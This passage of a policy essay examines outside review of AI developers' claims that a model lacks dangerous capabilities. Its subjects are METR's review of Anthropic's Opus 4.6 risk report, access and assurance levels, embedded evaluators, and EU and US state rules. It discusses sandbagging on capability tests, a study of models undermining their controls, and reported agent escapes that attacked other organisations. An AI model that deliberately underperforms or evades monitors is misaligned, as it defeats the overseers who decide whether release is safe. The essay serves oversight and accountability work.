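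METR concluded that the evidence in the report was "inadequate to establish" that the risk was very low. On that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic, but other evidence led it to agree. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and nobody had credibly reported the model automating a key field during months of public use. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and details of how employees used it, which helped, but METR still needed the outside evidence.

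### Why a right conclusion can still be a bad sign-off

The public's safety depends on whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous, and by METR's own account it probably wasn't. That is a good reason not to withdraw the model, but it doesn't justify Anthropic's sign-off. People sign before a release to decide whether it should go ahead, and Anthropic could not have known then that months of public use would pass without trouble. A developer that relies on such evidence has to release a model to find out whether releasing it was safe.

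The developer will also use the same method on its next model. If a survey almost always finds a model safe, it will be right while the models are safe, but reviewers will get no warning when one isn't. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a model can automate research. If the survey clears 95% of models that can't and 80% of models that can, a favourable result lowers their estimate only to about 8.6%. METR's report on Opus 4.6 explicitly did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by the time METR finished.

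Anthropic could also answer that it knew more than it put in its report. If so, the remedy is to write the evidence down before the executives sign. When a reviewer has to supply the evidence for the conclusion, readers must rely on the reviewer's judgement instead of the developer's declaration. Similarly, if a government institute later tested Model M on ten other networks and it failed on all of them, the executive's statement would look more plausible, but the executive had no such results when signing.

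### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic has to obtain a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report meets two conditions. It must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. It must also be "significantly redacted", meaning that someone who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted.

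The second condition is sensible, since outsiders can review a full public report without an invitation. The first has a serious weakness. If Anthropic wrongly declares its models below the threshold, the same mistake removes the requirement for an outside check of that declaration. Opus 4.6 would not have triggered a review under this rule, although METR found significant faults in the case for it.

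Since version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, the Trust has been able to fill this gap by requesting an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, public or private, whether or not the report meets the two conditions. When Mowshowitz (2026) wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested a review of the August report, and he thought it should at least request one for the next report. It is unclear whether the first condition now applies to any particular model, because in November Anthropic declared that the company had met the AI research threshold but that its newest model had not.

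The Trust must also approve the reviewers, and Anthropic has to consult the board about them. Reviewers need experience with dangerous-capability evaluations and with the ways such tests can mislead. They should have reasons to be candid, so a firm whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies is unsuitable. Neither the reviewing organisation, nor the people doing the review, nor their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their superiors also may not have a family member, partner or housemate at the company.

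Reviewers receive a version of the report with only legally necessary redactions, which is better access than most of Anthropic's staff have. Anthropic may give different sections to different specialists, provided at least one outsider sees each. This makes good use of expertise, but it could leave no outsider responsible for judging the overall conclusion.

The reviewers answer four questions about the substance:

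- whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks
- whether its reasoning is sound
- which important claims they disagree with, and why
- what would reduce the risks further

They also judge how extensive the redactions are, whether the stated reasons hold up, whether the redactions balance Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any hidden passage bears on a disagreement. METR did this for the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. It thought all five were appropriate, although it would have labelled one differently and thought Anthropic could publish some information from another. It also told readers that the hidden material had not greatly influenced its conclusions, so they could be fairly sure that the public version left out nothing decisive.

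Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The two executives have already approved the report by then, so the review comes too late to inform their decision, though it can still embarrass them. Anthropic hopes to move to a process in which reviewers finish before the board and the Trust consider the report.

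Thirty days may also be too short. METR took 52 days, from 6 March to 27 April, to produce its final reviews of a single section of the February report. It sent Anthropic its first list of disagreements after 19 days, so a reviewer working quickly could publish something useful within a month. But METR learned much of what it did, including the missing survey answer, through correspondence.

### How much access a reviewer needs

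A reviewer who runs tests also needs to know what they are allowed to do with the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) separates access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and describes three access levels, AL1 to AL3. The last column applies these levels to Model M.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What a reviewer could conclude if Model M kept failing |
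|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the reviewer sends requests and reads the answers | Minimal | "We could not get this version to steal the records." Refusals or hidden filters may explain the failures |
| AL2 | Grey-box: partial access beyond that, which might include a version without refusals or a way to fine-tune it | Substantial | "It still failed without its safeguards and after the further training we tried" |
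| AL3 | White-box: the reviewer can examine and alter the model's internal workings | Comprehensive | "It failed under the strongest methods we know, and we found no sign of a hidden ability in its workings or training records" |

An AL1 reviewer can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by drawing it out once, but showing that the ability is absent takes much more access. Fine-tuning was the best remedy for sandbagging in the experiments described earlier, but a reviewer who can only send requests can't fine-tune the model. Even an AL3 reviewer can't rule out a hidden ability with certainty, because researchers don't yet understand well enough how models work internally.

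Giving more people deep access also makes it more likely that someone will steal a copy of the model or leak the developer's trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues think technical controls and safeguards borrowed from other industries can probably manage these risks.

Access levels apply less well to reviews of arguments. To discover the missing survey answer, METR needed the survey's wording, the original responses and someone at Anthropic who would reply to its questions, but not access to Opus 4.6's internals.

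### How much assurance a review gives

Two reviewers with the same access can do very different amounts of work. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence an audit should give. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. AAL-4 involves continuous checking that could withstand deception by the company. Each level in between requires more evidence than the last and relies less on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

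Suppose reviewers examine whether Model M's 60 recorded attempts are the only ones. Their conclusions at each level might look like this:

| Level | What the reviewers might do | What they could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Read the record and question the testers for a few weeks | The record is consistent, assuming the developer has been honest |
| AAL-2 | Also inspect internal logs and interview staff of their own choosing | Several internal sources agree that there were only 60 complete attempts |
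| AAL-3 | Also rerun attempts and compare the logs with computing bills | An important omission is unlikely, even if some staff were careless or evasive |
| AAL-4 | Monitor testing as it happens, with controls that the developer can't switch off | The developer could not have hidden a success without the reviewers probably noticing |

METR's reviews of Anthropic are closer to the bottom of this scale than the top. In the pilot, METR couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computation had gone into its models, and it interviewed only one employee. But METR's questions did lead Anthropic to correct its account of the training.

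Even AAL-4 mainly protects against a dishonest or careless developer, not against a model that deliberately underperforms. A developer should therefore report both the review's assurance level and the strength of the elicitation.

### Independence and its costs

The agreements behind METR's two 2026 reviews gave Anthropic a general right to veto publication. Anthropic didn't use this right, and METR disclosed it. A veto can still influence what a reviewer writes, and the public would never see a blocked review. Anthropic reduced this danger by letting METR state publicly, from the start, that a review was under way, so people would have asked why if METR had then published nothing.

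METR wants future agreements to let companies remove confidential details but not block a whole review. It has already negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several companies, none of which had a right to approve it. But METR warned that this pilot, too, "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

Payment raises a similar problem. In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside the company. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant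 business with the developers they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but it would still have a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

Non-profit evaluators avoid some of this by using their own money, an arrangement Anthropic has discussed with several of them. But they are small, and demand for their work has grown suddenly. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). A common fund, like the one that pays for audit inspections, could help.

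Expertise is scarce too, and the people who have it often know or have worked with the developers' staff. Strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude some of the few people who can find a flaw in an argument about sandbagging. A sensible compromise is to bar financial interests and close personal ties, as Anthropic does, and to require reviewers to disclose looser ties.

Developers also have legitimate reasons for confidentiality, and the Frontier Model Forum would keep full threat models and detailed methods from the public. The reviewer's public statement therefore matters more, because for most people it is the only evidence about what the developer has withheld. A reviewer who sees everything but needs the developer's permission to publish criticism gives the public little reassurance.

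### What has come of the September pledges

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Dario Amodei pledged to let embedded evaluators see Anthropic's work much as an employee would. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this could help. Outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before public release, but the Hugging Face break-in involved a model at a much earlier stage. Testing the final version also reveals little about a company's monitoring or its response to warning signs.

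The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, though Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it doesn't seek to approve full reports but does redact confidential information.

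Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and SecureBio, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic's criteria include expertise and independence, and rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company they assess. How well the arrangement works will depend on whether METR can follow up unexpected findings and publish them.

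OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. Their tasks and terms differ:

| Assessor | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with a further study of its monitoring planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |
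| Transluce, a research group | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | Monitoring and correcting models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |

These assessments could uncover problems that a test at release would miss, especially in unreleased models. But they focus on how models behave and whether safeguards work. None directly checks a declaration that a model lacks the ability to help with weapons, although Apollo's and Transluce's work may show whether OpenAI's tests would detect a model that was deliberately underperforming.

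Critics argue that OpenAI has given its assessors much less than Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and their planned work but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

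Apollo won some useful rights in its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions, and it will list the questions it couldn't assess. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this freedom to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

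The rule on conversations is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. It also means an employee who knows a test was badly run can help Apollo only by pointing it to evidence it can get another way.

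Employees may be reluctant to talk to outside reviewers. In October, CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, and that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, and it disputed Balesni's claim that colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. Whoever is right, an evaluator like the one who objected to Model M's declaration would want to know which conversations could get them fired before talking to a reviewer.

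## What AI law requires

Apollo can study OpenAI's models only on terms that OpenAI has accepted. But since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to order a developer to open its model for testing. American states have relied more on requiring developers to publish what they do.

### The AI Act and its voluntary Code

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Under the Act, the most capable models carry "systemic risk", and their developers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

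The Act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out a detailed way to meet them. Developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same duties under the Act but must work out for itself how to prove that it has met them. Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

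The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* always covers four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer can therefore hardly avoid declaring that the model lacks certain capabilities. GPT-6 Astra has already reached the top level of OpenAI's scale for hacking, so OpenAI needs to add a higher tier to comply with the chapter.

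The developer may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable after adding a safety margin. The margin must allow for weak elicitation, improvements after the test and the past accuracy of similar assessments. That accuracy will be hard to estimate until developers start retesting old models and counting the mistakes in their earlier assessments.

### The EU Model Report

By the time a model goes on the market, the developer must give its EU Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The developer may redact only what national security law requires. The report must justify in detail the decision to proceed, state the safety margin and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also give all relevant test results and explain how testers elicited and scored them.

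The developer must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops a company from showing only flattering transcripts, but five samples can easily miss grading errors. If graders had wrongly marked a success as a failure in one of every 20 attempts, five samples would contain none of these mistakes about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The AI Office can ask for more.

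A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. It must send its justification without delay, but the model could be on sale for three weeks before the office sees the test results. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

The Code also requires developers to keep their declarations up to date. A developer must update the report if something seriously undermines the justification, such as new tools, more computation for each task or better testing methods. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update every six months even if nothing like this has happened. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

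The company must approve the report under its own procedures and explain how it decided to proceed, but no named person has to sign it. The Code describes one acceptable division of responsibility, in which a board committee oversees the process and an executive with no role in research or products monitors the risks. The heads of research and products manage those risks, so the people who run the business can still make the final decision.

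### How hard to search, and who else must look

Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond accepted best practice. Testers must minimise the risks of weak elicitation and sandbagging. They must at least get as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could, and give it the tools its users are likely to give it. Fine-tuning is one of several suggested techniques, so a developer could argue that it didn't need to fine-tune.

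The Code is more specific about time, describing at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. This period is an example, not a strict minimum. METR had half that with Claude Opus 5.5.

Appendix 3.5 requires independent outsiders to run evaluations as well. They must not depend on the developer financially or operationally, and it must not control their conclusions. For testing after release, a separate measure requires the developer to give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, which would rule out a general veto like the one in METR's 2026 agreements with Anthropic.

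One of the two exemptions from outside evaluation applies when a developer looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The developer must start searching early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and must then count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so developers may need this exemption often. The European Commission has been consulting experts on what qualifications and independence to require of evaluators.

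The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk. A model that qualifies is exempt from outside testing before and after release, and from the six-monthly updates.

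This saves effort on minor releases, but it depends on the reference model. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as one without going through the Code's full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The Code also appears to let a model cleared by comparison become the reference for the next. Several small gains could then add up to a large one before any outsider tested for it, which was OpenAI's worry about ChatGPT agent. The Code's main protection is that each comparison must include a wide enough safety margin.

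If Model M's declaration came under the Code, its record would have serious gaps:

| What the Code requires | What Model M's record shows | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation that matches the relevant attackers | No ready-made hacking scripts, although anyone can download one | No |
| A safety margin | The developer tested only the theft itself, with no easier task as an early limit | No |
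| Tests by independent outsiders | A government institute read the withheld material but ran no tests | No, unless an exemption applies |
| Conditions that would undermine the justification | A forecast that better scaffolding could let Model M succeed within six months | Yes |
| Random samples of the results | Logs of every attempt | Yes, once the developer sends some |
| An account of the decision | The executive read the objection, but gave no reasons for overruling it | Only partly |

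### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer can also be fined for refusing a request for information or giving a misleading answer. So if the Commission asks about a test, an incomplete answer can be an offence even if the model is harmless.

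The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, describes how the Commission can test a model. The Commission can demand the weights, the source code, and the ability to inspect and change the system while using it. Its access can match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. It can also require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers were doing. None of the private reviews described earlier gave outsiders a legal right to access this deep.

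In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding, before it opens formal proceedings. It has five years from the end of an offence to impose a fine, though an investigation interrupts that period. The long period is useful when a developer has declared that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because better methods may reveal only years later that the test was bad.

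So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. In late August it sent its first formal requests, some of them about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). It then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that she had sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there were and which had affected Europe. The companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

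KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings within weeks or in January 2027. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies. By then, the Commission had fined neither company and had not established how much testing is enough to support a declaration that a dangerous capability is absent.

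The first question in the two cases may be whether the Act applies at all. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, whereas these agents escaped during testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the Commission would not apply the rules to testing as such, but that they apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. On that reading, a developer could use a model internally based on a poor declaration, and the Commission could step in only after something had gone wrong.

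The Commission will also need people who can judge the evidence. It added 38 staff to the AI Office as enforcement began (KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*) and is building secure facilities to test models itself (etailment's *EU-Kommission*, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

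### California

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and update it yearly, and must report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state (ZwillGen, 2025). They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. As enacted, the law requires that report to summarise the developer's risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators, and it sets no standard for the tests.

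An analysis for the California Assembly calls this "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Legislators chose it because the governor had vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each, which only California's attorney general can seek. Anthropic's share offering raised more than $81 billion, so damage to a company's reputation would probably matter more than the fine.

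The ban doesn't cover statements the developer made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. To punish an executive who sincerely believed that 60 failures justified the word "cannot", the state would have to show that this belief was unreasonable, and the law doesn't specify how much testing a reasonable developer would do. The evaluator's written objection might be the best evidence against the company.

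A developer can also be fined for breaking its own published framework. If Model M's developer had promised in its framework to fine-tune every model before declaring a capability absent, skipping that step could have been a violation. The risk of a fine makes precise promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

In September 2026, the governor signed two further laws on the people who check AI. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organisations, which must have suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. Neither law requires developers to prove that a capability is absent.

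California has until 1 January 2028 to certify the first verification organisations. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article reposted by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. A certified organisation may likewise be formally independent but still rely on a developer to donate the resources it needs.

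### New York, Illinois and the White House

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it relies mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours. Those who fail to report or make false statements can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside checks by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. These audits will reveal more about a developer's declaration that a model lacks a dangerous capability if auditors examine the evidence and not only the procedure. Even a thorough audit could come months after the developer relied on that declaration to release the model.

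President Trump signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could all improve a sign-off, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

The federal government can also challenge the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court, and Congress can override them.

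| Instrument | Legal force | What it requires of a developer | Who outside the company checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act is binding, with fines since August 2026. The Code is voluntary | Under the Code, state-of-the-art elicitation, a safety margin and a full report to the AI Office | Independent evaluators, with two exemptions. The Commission can also test the model |
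| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | A published framework that it follows, a summary of its risk assessments, and no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | No required outside reviewer, but it must disclose any part that outside evaluators played |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | SB 813 sets up a voluntary system from January 2027. AB 1405 creates a registry | No duty to prove a capability absent | Certified verification organisations and registered auditors, if a developer uses them |
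| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | A published safety framework and prompt incident reports | A state office oversees developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | An audit every year | An independent auditor |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and a board committee | An external auditor |

### Should the law say how much searching is enough?

None of these instruments sets the success rate a developer must rule out, the confidence required, or how often its testers must be able to find an ability that is present. The Code comes closest, but under it one developer might run 60 attempts without fine-tuning and another 1,422 with it. The AI Office could reasonably tell the first that it had not searched hard enough, but the Code does not specify how much testing between these two would meet a developer's duty.

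A clear minimum would make carelessness easier to punish, because the state would no longer have to prove that an executive's sincere belief was unreasonable. It would also protect careful developers from rivals who save time and money by searching less. A small regulator can check a number more easily than judge a long argument. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that pressed the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years".

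The AI Act shows the risk that a number written into law will become outdated. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Only a handful of models passed that threshold when the Act was adopted. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter intended the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. A required number of attempts or tokens could become outdated even faster, because the benefit of extra computation varies so much between tasks and model generations.

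A fixed minimum could also legally protect developers who run bad tests. If the law required 59 straight failures, Model M's developer could meet the requirement with 60 attempts on one unrepresentative network. Its lawyers would then cite its compliance as proof that the search was adequate.

For now, it would be better to specify what developers must disclose and leave the required levels to guidance that regulators can revise. Each developer would have to state the success rate it had ruled out, its confidence in that figure, the kind of attacker it assumed and whether its testers had found the ability in a model known to have it. The Code's safety chapter drafters proposed reviewing the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases and continuing guidance from the AI Office. The Commission could also publish its reasons when it decides a case. American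 courts made the duty to search government records more specific in this way, by explaining in successive cases what an agency had failed to do.

This would leave some developers unsure whether they had done enough, and a few would exploit the uncertainty. But it would change what Model M's executive could sign. The developer would have to write that it had ruled out a success rate above 5% per attempt, but only on one network and only if the attempts were independent. An executive who still wanted to write "cannot" would have to write it directly below that sentence.
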